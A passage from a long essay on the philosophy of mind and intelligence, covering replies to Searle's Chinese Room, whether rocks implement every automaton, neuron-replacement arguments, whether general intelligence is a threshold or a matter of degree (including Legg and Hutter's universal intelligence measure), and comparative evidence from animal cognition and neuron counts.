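This answer assumes that if he does not understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. A similar assumption about abilities would be false. Someone could memorise a procedure for manipulating strings of digits that, unknown to her, encodes a chess program. Her answers would be good chess moves even if she had never heard of chess. Searle could reply that she is playing chess without understanding it. His better point is that only the quality of the answers gives us reason to believe in a second mind here, and whether good answers guarantee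 understanding is the question in dispute.

I think this leaves the two sides level.

The thought experiment shows that Searle does not understand Chinese, but it provides no independent way to tell whether anything else in the room does. Intuition is also a poor guide to such an unfamiliar process. If the program needed a trillion steps for each character of its answers, and Searle carried out one step per second, each character would take him about 32,000 years.

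Supporters of the robot reply would put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols were connected to things in the world. Searle observes that this concedes that a program alone is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still sees only shapes. A defender can answer that the symbols get their meaning from the robot's connection with the world, whether or not the man inside knows about it. The two sides again disagree about whether his ignorance matters.

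In the brain simulator reply, the program imitates every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain. If the simulation does not understand Chinese, it is hard to see why the speaker does. Searle responds by imagining a man who follows the program to open and close valves in a system of water pipes, where each connection stands for a synapse. He finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. In his view, they copy the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to cause mental states. But Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, points out that a hundred billion neurons do produce conscious experience, even though that seems just as odd.

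### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle also sees no reason to expect a simulated mind to be a mind, since nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave them wet or simulated lactation to produce milk. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted by MediaPost, likewise points out that a simulated hurricane creates no real wind.

Simulating some other things does produce the real thing. A comment on the essay *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* gives the example of a simulated calculator, which really does add and multiply. Adding means getting from some numbers to their total, and the simulated calculator does that, whereas a simulated storm contains none of the moving air and water that make up a storm.

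Many mental achievements seem to be like sums, in that simulating them is the same as doing them. A proof that a simulated mathematician finds is a real proof, and a simulated brain connected to a body would really move its arms, which is all that mechanism requires. Pain is much harder to classify. If pain is a pattern of processing, a complete simulation of the pattern would hurt. If pain is more like milk, which a simulation can't produce, the simulation would not hurt. Comparing pain to sums or milk can't settle this, because either comparison depends on an assumption about what kind of thing a mind is.

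Searle argues that even a calculator that prints "4" after "2 plus 2" does not know that the symbol means four, and that only its users interpret the symbols as numbers.

### Whether a rock runs every program

If computation depends entirely on interpretation, a suitable interpretation might make any object run any program. Searle claimed in 1990 that the wall behind him could count as running the word processor WordStar. Putnam had already published a proof of a similar claim in 1988, which Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out and disputes. It goes like this:

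1. Take a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, once a minute. In seven minutes it goes through ABABABA.
2. Choose a rock and consider it from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice.
3. Use "A" as a label for every state that the rock is in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" for every state in the other three.
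4. Under these labels the rock goes through ABABABA, so it runs the machine.

The same trick works for any finite automaton without inputs, however complicated. So if running the right program is enough to have a mind, rocks might have minds. And if brains compute only in the sense that rocks do, computationalism is an empty claim. Mechanism is unaffected, because relabelling a rock's states does not make it answer questions.

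Chalmers replies that the labels record only what happened on one occasion. To implement a machine, a system must go to a state labelled B *whenever* it is in one labelled A. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state with no label. The system must also follow the machine's rules for states that never came up during the run.

A lamp with one push-button shows the difference. It has two states, on and off. Pressing the button changes the state, and otherwise the lamp stays as it is. A real lamp implements this two-state machine even on a day when nobody touches it, because it would respond correctly in all four combinations of state and input.

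Chalmers admits that this requirement is still too weak. A rock that contained a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings would satisfy it for every machine without inputs. He therefore adds that the states of a machine complex enough for a mind have many parts, each of which must correspond to a separate region of the physical system and affect the other parts as the machine's rules require. A rock has nothing that matches the billions of interacting parts in a brain. A false implementation is still logically possible if every part keeps a record of all the others, but one with only three parts would grow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger within 100 steps.

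This deals with rocks and walls, but it does not settle which computation a system performs. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, describe an electronic gate that gives 5 volts only when both of its inputs are at 5 volts. The gate computes "and" if 5 volts means "true", but "or" if 0 volts means "true". Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow one system to implement several complex automata at once, in which case it might have several minds. Chalmers accepts this and uses it to defend the systems reply. When a man carries out a program by hand, there are two separate causal structures, one in his brain and one in the marks on paper, and Chalmers would expect each to have a mind.

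A more serious difficulty is that Chalmers's test depends on what a system *would* have done, whereas experience presumably depends on what actually happens in it. Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given program. If that sequence were all that mattered for experience, the problem about rocks would return. Campero and colleagues mention a related point by the philosopher Colin Klein, that anaesthetics presumably work by stopping neurons that would have fired, rather than by affecting ones that would have stayed silent anyway. One possible reply is that a silent neuron can carry information too, as a zero does in a computer's memory.

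### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers's account of implementation suits functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, whatever material it occurs in. His main argument that this holds for conscious experience imagines replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of someone's brain, with parts that affect one another exactly as her neurons do, would have no experience.
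2. Surgeons replace her neurons one by one with chips that respond to every signal as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes.
3. Since she is conscious at the start and not at the end, her experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, could switch off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.
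5. If it faded, there would be a stage at which she saw only a dull pink but sincerely described, and judged herself to be seeing, a vivid red. She would be conscious, rational and wrong about almost everything she was experiencing.
6. Both possibilities are implausible, so the silicon copy would probably be conscious.

Chalmers offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. It is fairly persuasive against the idea that silicon as such prevents experience. But a sceptic who distrusts what the finished copy says about its experience can also distrust what the half-replaced person says. Her reports are bound to stay the same because of how the chips work, so they are not independent evidence about what she feels.

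Other critics doubt that the replacement in step 2 is possible. Campero and colleagues report an argument by the philosopher Rosa Cao that a neuron's function cannot be separated from its material. A neuron responds to many chemicals, in ways that depend on its history, and constantly rebuilds its own connections. Anything that did all this might have to be much like a neuron. Flux's *The myth of mind uploading* (2026) compares the thought experiment to the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one at a time. They could do this because planks are separate parts with a definite shape and purpose.

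Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that Chalmers's principle, that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences, could hold even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have that organisation. Cao's argument would then prevent us from using the principle to conclude that computers could be conscious, but it would not show that a computer could not calculate what neurons do.

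A brain made of chips also differs from a program on an ordinary computer. The chips affect one another directly, as neurons do, whereas an ordinary processor works through a list of instructions and stores the simulated neurons as numbers in memory. Someone could accept that the brain made of chips has experiences but doubt that the program does.

### Whether experience depends on life

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. He accepts that AI systems are arguably already intelligent in some ways, but treats consciousness as a separate question. According to Campero and colleagues, he reasons that living things must constantly regulate their bodies to stay alive, and that this need shapes them at every level, down to their cells. On his account, a brain therefore has no clean division between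 mind and material like the one between software and hardware, so nobody could separate the mind from the brain and run it elsewhere.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things. He does not claim that only animals could ever be conscious. His view also doesn't require anything uncomputable. In a summary of Seth's case, Alex O'Connor mentions that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to include metabolism. That makes the simulation larger, but chemistry is in principle no harder to compute than electrical signals.

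Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If a machine could regulate itself in the relevant way, being alive in the ordinary sense might not matter. Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, starts from the view opposite to Seth's, that consciousness is a functional property of certain computational systems and does not depend on their material. He proposes to study how models of the self arise among communicating programs. Even if such models appeared, a supporter of Seth could deny that the programs felt anything.

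The available examples do not help much either. Every creature that people confidently regard as conscious is alive, but every one also has a nervous system that processes information in complex ways. Few people think bacteria and plants are conscious, so life alone does not seem to be enough. It is harder to test whether life is necessary, because there is no agreed way to detect experience in something that is not alive.

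### Which objections deny computability

Campero and colleagues sort 14 objections to consciousness in digital computers by level and by force. The three levels, adapted from the neuroscientist David Marr, are what outputs a system gives for its inputs, what algorithm it uses, and what it is physically made of. The weakest objections are only that computation isn't what makes a system conscious, the next that digital consciousness would be very hard to achieve, and the strongest that it is impossible. The four researchers disagree about which objections succeed.

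Force and computability are different matters. The table divides the objections by whether they imply that a computer could not reproduce what a brain does:

| Level | Denies computability | Grants computability, at least in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Gödel's theorem; chaotic interaction between brain, body and world | Consciousness takes too much computation in practice |
| Algorithm | Analogue processing, if it computes something that digital machines cannot | Analogue processing in other versions; timing and architecture; representations that need a user |
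| Physical make-up | Quantum events, in Penrose's version | Triviality; integrated information; splitting one computer into two; electromagnetic fields; biological complexity; life itself |

The entry for chaos follows Campero and colleagues' reading of Landgrebe and Smith, who have since said they do not deny computability in this sense. That leaves very few objections in the middle column.

Some of the strongest objections to digital consciousness are compatible with human thought being fully computable. Integrated information theory, for example, measures consciousness by how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole. The measure is zero for any network in which signals only travel forwards. But such a network can produce the same outputs for the same inputs as one with loops, so on this theory a conscious system and an unconscious one could behave identically. Supporters also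 hold that an ordinary computer would score very low even while simulating a brain, because its physical connections would be nothing like the brain's.

Someone who accepts this theory can consistently believe both that a Turing machine could reproduce everything a person says and does and that the computer running it would have no mind. Searle's and Seth's views also allow both beliefs. The computer's descriptions of its feelings would not settle whether it had a mind, because a perfect imitation of a person would give those descriptions whether or not it had feelings.

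## Whether general intelligence is a threshold or a matter of degree

If a Turing machine can do everything a person does, some programs behave intelligently. Most programs, such as one that prints 0 and 1 in turn, do not. General intelligence, the ability to cope with many different kinds of task, might be something a few programs have and the rest lack entirely, or something programs have in varying degrees.

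### Three kinds of jump

People who call intelligence "discontinuous" can mean three different things:

| Kind of jump | What changes suddenly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In computability | Which functions a system can compute at all | A finite automaton gains an unlimited tape and can check the brackets in strings of any length |
| With size | How well a system performs, after a small increase in its size or resources | A program fails until the computer has just enough memory to hold it |
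| Over time | How well the best existing system performs, from one year to the next | A laboratory finishes a machine far better than any before it |

Evidence for a threshold in formal computing power is not evidence for a sudden rise in ability as machines grow, or for a sudden rise over time, and the same holds between any two of these. A finite automaton with enough states can check whether the brackets balance in any string of up to 20, so a Turing machine's unlimited tape makes no difference on strings that short. Extra memory can make a useless program useful without changing the program. Even if ability rose smoothly with size, it would jump over time if a laboratory replaced its largest machine with one a thousand times larger. A steep rise in ability with size could take years if engineers enlarged their machines very slowly.

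### The argument that intelligence is no exception

One argument against a threshold starts from computability:

1. Human minds are computable, so some Turing machine could behave as people do.
2. That machine would use the same basic operations as every other program.
3. The only known sharp threshold in general computing power is universality, the ability to imitate every Turing machine.
4. Very simple systems are universal.
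5. So universality cannot be what separates people from mice.
6. What separates them must be a difference in programs, speed and memory, and such differences come in degrees.

The case for step 1 is indirect, but nobody has found an uncomputable process in the brain. Step 2 follows from step 1 but proves little, because very different things can be made from the same parts, just as great novels and shopping lists use the same letters.

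Step 3 needs qualifying, because there are thresholds below universality. A finite automaton crosses one if it gains a stack, a pile of notes where it can read only the top one. Universality is the highest known threshold. Only hypercomputation would go beyond it, and nobody has observed that.

Step 4 is not in doubt. In 2009, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published a universal Turing machine with only 15 states and two symbols, so its table needs at most 30 rules. Rule 110, which is simpler still, governs a row of cells that are each on or off and all update together. A cell is on at the next step unless it and both its neighbours are on, or it and its right-hand neighbour are both off. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that this rule can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row.

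Even an untrained language model can be universal. A language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text and adds it to the end. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, translated the 15-state machine into 1,857 rules for extending a string. Each rule looks at two symbols and adds one or two more at the end, then the process moves one symbol along. With a suitable prompt, Meta's Llama 4 followed every rule correctly. Untrained networks with random weights also did so if they were large enough and a separately trained code translated the symbols for them.

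Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program, because people can instruct it in ordinary language, but does not add computing power. They also infer that language models fail at planning or reasoning because of poor prompts, not an inherent computational limit. That is true only in the sense that it is also true of the 15-state machine. The proof only requires the network to reproduce a table of 1,857 entries, while a string of unlimited length supplies the memory.

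Step 5 does not follow as it stands, because step 4 shows that universality is not enough for intelligence, but not that mice have it. A person with pencil and paper can follow the rules of any Turing machine, and nobody has taught a mouse to do that. A mouse's brain probably has more than enough neurons for a universal machine, if somebody could rewire them, but this does not make the mouse programmable. So universality could be one of the things people have and mice lack. It still cannot explain why people are intelligent, since a table of 30 rules is also universal.

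The last step is the weakest. Programs differ by degrees in length, since one can be a single symbol longer than another, but their abilities need not rise evenly with length. Deleting one character can stop a program from running at all. Replacing an exponential method with a polynomial one can make an enormous difference, and the better program might be only a few lines longer.

A general method of learning might be an improvement of this kind. The argument gives good reason to think that intelligence does not begin at a threshold in computing power, but a small change to a program could still produce a great deal of intelligence.

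### Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence

Wolfram goes further than step 4. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he proposes the principle of computational equivalence, which holds that almost every process whose behaviour is not obviously simple is equivalent in computational sophistication. It implies that a brain is no more sophisticated, in this sense, than a turbulent fluid or Rule 110.

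Wolfram's evidence comes mainly from experiments with simple programs, many of which produce very complicated patterns. But complicated behaviour doesn't guarantee universality. Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently proved in the 1950s that some undecidable problems are strictly easier than the halting problem. So there could be systems that aren't universal but whose future no algorithm can always predict. Wolfram's principle allows for exceptions, and nobody has proved that they are rare in nature.

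A more important criticism is that machines with equal computing power can differ greatly in speed and usefulness. Two universal machines can compute the same functions, given unlimited time and the right program. But if one takes a million times as long, a reply that should take a second takes eleven and a half days. Rule 110 could in principle hold a conversation, but only if somebody wrote a program for conversation and encoded it in the starting row. In a review of the book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil objected that such systems, left to run, keep producing the same kind of pattern and never develop into anything like an insect or a person.

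Even if the principle is true, it leaves open how rare intelligent programs are and how suddenly ability increases as a program becomes more like an intelligent one.

### People as universal explainers

Deutsch, whose physical principle concerns universal computers, believes that people have crossed a different threshold. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes them as "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. His reasoning is roughly this:

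1. People can create new explanations, and do not depend on a fixed stock of inherited ones.
2. If an explanation is too long or too slow for an unaided brain, people can use paper and computers to add memory and speed.
3. No law of nature puts some explanations beyond people but within reach of other thinking beings.
4. So any other thinking being, however advanced, could be faster or know more, but could not understand anything that people are unable to understand in principle.

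On this view, a program either can create explanations in this open-ended way or cannot. The argument from simple universal machines doesn't refute Deutsch, because he places the threshold in the program, not in computing power. He agrees that an ordinary laptop is a universal computer but denies that it is an explainer.

The difficulty is in step 3. Computational universality has an exact definition, and anyone can check the proof that a particular machine has it. Nobody has given a comparable definition of an explanation, or a proof that people could reach all of them. Science's success in explaining things from atoms to galaxies is some evidence that human understanding has a very wide range, but much weaker evidence that the range has no limit, because people might be unable to recognise the explanations they were missing.

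*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a post on an internet forum about AI safety, makes a similar claim by direct comparison with Turing machines. A set of rules for manipulating data is either universal or not, and rules that fall just short are far less capable. The post argues that general intelligence is also binary, "with nothing in-between". It argues that people can in principle comprehend any system, because they can model any mathematical object, if necessary with pen and paper, and everything in nature has a mathematical description. The post adds that any agent in a world too large to fit in its mind would need the same ability, because it could never know in advance what kinds of pattern it would have to understand.

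This argument infers understanding from the ability to carry out a computation. A person with enough paper can follow any program, but Turing's clerk did that without insight, and Searle could follow a program for Chinese without learning the language. Someone who calculated by hand how a protein folds might have no idea what the figures were about. Rule 110 can also follow any program. Comprehension takes more than that, and the comparison with Turing machines gives no reason to think that what it adds is all-or-nothing.

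The post also concedes that the effects of general intelligence can appear later than the mechanism that produces them, which weakens the link between its argument and visible jumps. A system may need to "grow" into its intelligence, because the new mechanism may at first have little computing power or rarely control what the system does. The post's example is that people with modern-sized brains spent thousands of years as hunter-gatherers before they built civilisations.

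That seems reasonable, since a computer with a kilobyte of memory is just as programmable as one with a gigabyte, though it can do far less. But it means general intelligence could be binary while ability rose gradually with size and over time. The post still predicts a sudden rise in AI, because the mechanism might first form in a system that already had enormous computing power. This is a prediction about how engineers will build AI and does not follow from the claim that intelligence is binary. The post also acknowledges that it would be very hard to tell from the outside whether a system had a weak version of the mechanism, which makes the binary claim hard to test.

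### A graded score for intelligence

The best-known mathematical definition treats intelligence as a quantity. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define it informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Its intelligence is

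Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra digit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-digit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-digit program about one in a million.

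Simpler environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and they want their measure to reward the same preference.

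They rank several agents by this measure. One that acts at random scores low. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it can only play chess, which has a tiny weight. An agent that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation does better than both. It still fails in an environment that rewards it only for doing something different from last time, which an agent with a slightly longer memory can master. An agent that also plans one step ahead does better still. It will climb a playground slide for the reward of sliding down, while the others usually stay at the bottom and collect a smaller reward. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights them by simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

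AIXI is uncomputable, because no machine can work out K for every environment, but this does not seem to put perfect intelligence beyond a sharp boundary. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove for a similar version of the measure that computable agents can come as close as one likes to any score an agent can have, including AIXI's. A lookup table of AIXI's early actions is enough, because later rewards count for less and less.

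However, a graded scale does not guarantee gradual progress. Leike and Hutter describe an environment where one of two possible first actions brings full reward forever and the other brings none. If this environment has 99.9% of the total weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. The example is artificial, but it shows that agents' scores on a continuous scale can still have a large gap in the middle.

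The measure also doesn't show how intelligence changes with size, because it ignores the resources an agent uses. Legg and Hutter leave these out deliberately, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it *more* intelligent just because its brain was smaller. To find out whether ability jumps with size, someone would have to build agents of many sizes and compare their scores.

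### Which machine sets the weights

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K depends on a choice of universal machine, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of digits, because one universal machine can simulate another with a program of fixed length. But this number can be large, and 20 extra digits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

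Leike and Hutter show that an agent's score depends heavily on the choice of reference machine. For any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that works normally as long as the agent behaves that way and gives no more reward once the agent does anything else. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has a very short program and therefore most of the weight, so an agent that does nothing can score almost as high as any agent can. On another machine, AIXI scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

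A natural reply is to use only simple reference machines not designed to favour a particular agent. Legg and Veness tested this idea in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) by generating random environments with one such machine. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small modifications to the machine did not change the overall results. This is encouraging, but they tried only one basic design, and nobody has found a principled way to choose the right machine.

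The preference for simplicity is disputable too. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 digits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on the few below that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the definition. Legg and Hutter's formula shows that it is possible to define intelligence as a matter of degree, but its ranking of agents depends on weights that somebody has to choose.

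### Whether there is a single scale at all

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, start from nearly the same informal definition as Legg and Hutter. They conclude that any single score requires arbitrary choices, because there is no correct way to sort the many possible goals and environments into types and decide how much each should count. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible model gives a very different figure. They regard general intelligence as a matter of degree along a huge number of dimensions, with no sharp break between narrow and general systems.

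If they are right, the claim that "intelligence jumped" is incomplete. Suppose one system scores 90 on mathematics and 20 on handling objects, while another scores 50 on both. With equal weights, the first leads 55 to 50. If handling objects counts for three quarters of the total, the second leads 50 to 37.5. Whether replacing the second system with the first would be an advance therefore depends on the weights.

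But some comparisons do not depend on the weights. A third system that scored 95 and 60 would beat both others however much each task counted. A sudden improvement in nearly every ability at once would therefore be a jump on any reasonable scale, and a single ability could also jump by itself. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument allows both possibilities, but it does mean anyone who reports a jump should say which tasks it covers.

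Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, find that this disagreement affects how researchers interpret the same results. "Realists" think that intelligence is one universal capacity, and when larger AI models improve steadily at many tasks, they see progress towards it. "Pluralists" think that there are many separate capacities with no common measure, so they see only improvement at particular tests. The strictest pluralists reject all comparisons of intelligence between different kinds of system. For example, they see no sense in ranking a desert ant against an animal that navigates by landmarks, because the ant finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has walked, which works very well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge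 a drawback of this view. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, nearly every species alive today is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes much.

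## What brains and evolution show about gradual intelligence

Evolution has produced brains of many sizes, so animals offer some evidence about whether ability rises smoothly or suddenly as brains grow. Charles Darwin argued in 1871 that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes him as seeing "no fundamental difference between man and the higher animals in their mental faculties". But he still thought the difference was large, writing in a passage quoted in *why are we so odd?!* (Penn, 2011) that it would remain "immense" even if breeding had improved an ape as much as it had improved the dog.

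Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that Darwin was wrong to think human and animal minds differ only in degree, not in kind. They accept that many animals notice relations they can perceive, such as two shapes looking alike, but argue that only people reason about relations between relations. For example, preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

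### Same and different

The usual test uses pairs of shapes. An animal that sees AA must choose BB over CD, and one that sees EF must choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans, baboons and pigeons have all passed some version of it. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass by estimating how varied each pair is and choosing the closest match, without any general idea of sameness.

A 2001 experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues suggests that baboons judge whether icons are the same or different by how much variety they see. Two baboons and two people learned the task with sets of 16 icons, either all alike or all different. The researchers then cut the sample to two icons. The people did about as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were alike, but fell to chance when they differed. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, explains the pattern. It is 4 bits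 for 16 different icons, only 1 bit for two different icons, and always 0 for identical icons, so two different icons look almost uniform to an animal that judges by variety.

Baboons also transfer the idea poorly. In another study, they learned to judge whether two objects looked the same and to sort food from other objects. They then needed an average of 14,576 more trials to judge reliably whether two new objects belonged to the same category.

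In 2008 the only evidence that an animal had made a true analogy came from Sarah, a chimpanzee who had learned to use plastic tokens as words. In 1981 researchers reported that she matched the relation between a padlock and a key with the relation between a tin can and a can opener, but by 2008 nobody had repeated the result. When other researchers later tested her on geometric analogies, they found that she was counting differences. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling, because each involved two changes.

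Later results have narrowed the gap. Crows and their relatives have matched pairs by relations of shape, colour or size, and apes have learned the same kind of task more readily. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, had suggested that animals might do better if they first had the experiences that prepare children for relational thought. Four-year-old children also often fail the matching test but can pass after practising a simpler one, so a subject who fails may only have misunderstood what the experimenter wants.

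None of this refutes Penn and colleagues, because matching pairs doesn't require an animal to distinguish between roles, as understanding "John loves Mary" does. But their claim of "compelling evidence of an absence" is too strong, because the animals' performance depends so much on how researchers train and test them.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Penn and colleagues accept that evolution contains no unbridgeable gaps, and they describe the difference as one in the *degree* to which minds can handle such relations. Thomas Suddendorf replied in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) that the gap looks like a discontinuity because our closest relatives are extinct. Fossil skulls fill part of the gap in brain size, although they can't show whether these relatives could make analogies. Australopithecines had brains of roughly 450 cubic centimetres, early *Homo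 erectus* often had about twice that, and people today have about 1,350.

### Counting neurons

Brain size is a poor guide to the number of neurons, because some animals pack them more densely than others. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped to develop a simple way to count them. She dissolves brain tissue into a soup of cell nuclei, stirs it until it is even, and counts the neurons' nuclei in small samples. Her group's published figures include these, except that the chimpanzee's total is an estimate from its brain size and the count of its cortex comes from a separate study of one hemisphere:

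| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | about 28 billion | about 7 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 0.09 kg | 6 billion | 1.7 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

In rodents, larger brains have larger, less densely packed neurons, so a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain of about 35 kilograms. In primates, the number of neurons rises almost in proportion to brain weight. The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, so Herculano-Houzel concluded that it is a scaled-up primate brain.

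In her data, elephants have three times as many neurons as people but do not outrank them on this measure, because nearly all of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, among other functions. *Scaling the human niche* (2025) finds that humans have more neurons in the cortex than any other species in her data.

Whales are harder to explain. *A Regional Dopamine-Serotonin Control Model of Conscious State* (2025) cites an estimate of 37 billion cortical neurons in the long-finned pilot whale, more than twice the human number. The estimate comes from a different counting method, so the comparison is rough, but it is still a reason not to rank minds by neuron count alone.

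Neuron counts also leave out how neurons are connected. The review *Evolution of the human brain* stresses that wiring and the time signals take to travel limit what any brain can do, so extra neurons need not make a brain proportionally more capable. Some parts of the human brain have also changed more than others. According to *The prefrontal cortex*, the functions of the prefrontal cortex form a continuum from monkeys to humans, but its foremost part has expanded greatly in humans and seems to help people connect distant events and ideas.

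The evidence from cell types is weaker. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution of higher forms of intelligence* reports that Von Economo neurons, which some researchers connect with complex social behaviour, evolved separately in primates, whales, elephants and raccoons. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* describes a gene connected with speech, FOXP2, that is active in more layers of the cortex in primates than in other mammals such as mice, a difference that does not separate people from chimpanzees.

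Some genes are specific to the human line. ARHGAP11B makes the cells that produce neurons divide more often, which fits the idea of a scaled-up brain. When researchers put SRGAP2C into mice, connections between neurons develop more slowly and become more numerous, so this gene may also have changed the wiring of the human brain. Neither gene seems to be the source of a new faculty, although many small changes to the wiring could add up to one.

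### More capacity or a new faculty

Psychologists have proposed various single causes of human intelligence, including grammar, understanding other minds and Penn's relational reasoning. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) call these "silver bullets" and reject them all in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. They propose that evolution increased the amount of information the human brain can store and pass between its systems in a given time. In their view, this general increase improved language, tool use and social understanding together.

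Their best evidence is that people outperform other animals even at simple tasks that have nothing to do with any of the proposed faculties:

| Task | People | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to pick the odd one out of three objects, to 90% accuracy | About 200 trials at ages 3 to 5 | Chimpanzees 2,208 trials, monkeys 3,508 |
| Learning to recognise pictures | More than 2,500 in five hours | Baboons 3,500 to 5,000 in three to five years |
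| Telling sequences apart, to 90% accuracy | 30 trials | Macaques 400 trials |
| Tapping out a remembered sequence of locations | Up to six | Baboons three or four |

Chimpanzees and people differ less on number tasks. In one task, numerals flashed on a screen for less than a second, and chimpanzees then had to touch their positions in numerical order. After a year of practice, they got 65% right with six numerals, compared with 80% for people. With five, they generally scored within the human range. Cantlon and Piantadosi also report that a species' number of cortical neurons helps predict how precisely it judges quantities.

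A gradual increase in capacity could still produce abrupt changes in what an animal can learn. The sequence ABAB contains a repeating pair, but an animal that can hold only three items has at most ABA, which is too short to reveal the pattern. Room for one more item makes a new class of patterns learnable. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also has four terms. Ability would then jump with size because of a small improvement in memory, without a new kind of mechanism.

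The bonobo Kanzi could tell "put some water in the Coke" from the same request with the drinks reversed, so he made some use of word order. But he had trouble when asked to give someone two foods at once, which suggests that his limit was memory rather than grammar. People reach a similar limit with more complex sentences, such as "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed".

Cantlon and Piantadosi also draw on a theorem about computers. If a machine's working memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of its input, it can recognise only the patterns that a finite automaton can, so the amount of memory can determine the kind of computation. The theorem isn't direct evidence about brains, because it concerns inputs of unlimited length and every brain has a fixed amount of memory. The threshold is also very low even for long inputs, at about 4 in base 2 for a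 string of a million symbols.

Cantlon and Piantadosi's own figures also create a difficulty, because if chimpanzees can hold five numerals in mind, an analogy must require more than room for four items. They could answer that holding items is easier than relating them, and their definition of capacity does include passing information between systems. But then the theory needs a measure of that ability that does not depend on the tasks it is supposed to explain. They acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure directly.

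The experiments may also underestimate animals. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, tested a related theory, that people have a special memory for sequences. They suspected that animals do badly partly because the usual sequences are meaningless to them. In an earlier experiment, bonobos had not learned after 2,400 trials to press one button when a screen turned blue and then yellow, and another after any other order. Reindl and colleagues instead let chimpanzees watch someone drop a ball of paper and some food into a tube. If the paper went in first, it kept the food within reach, but otherwise the food fell through.

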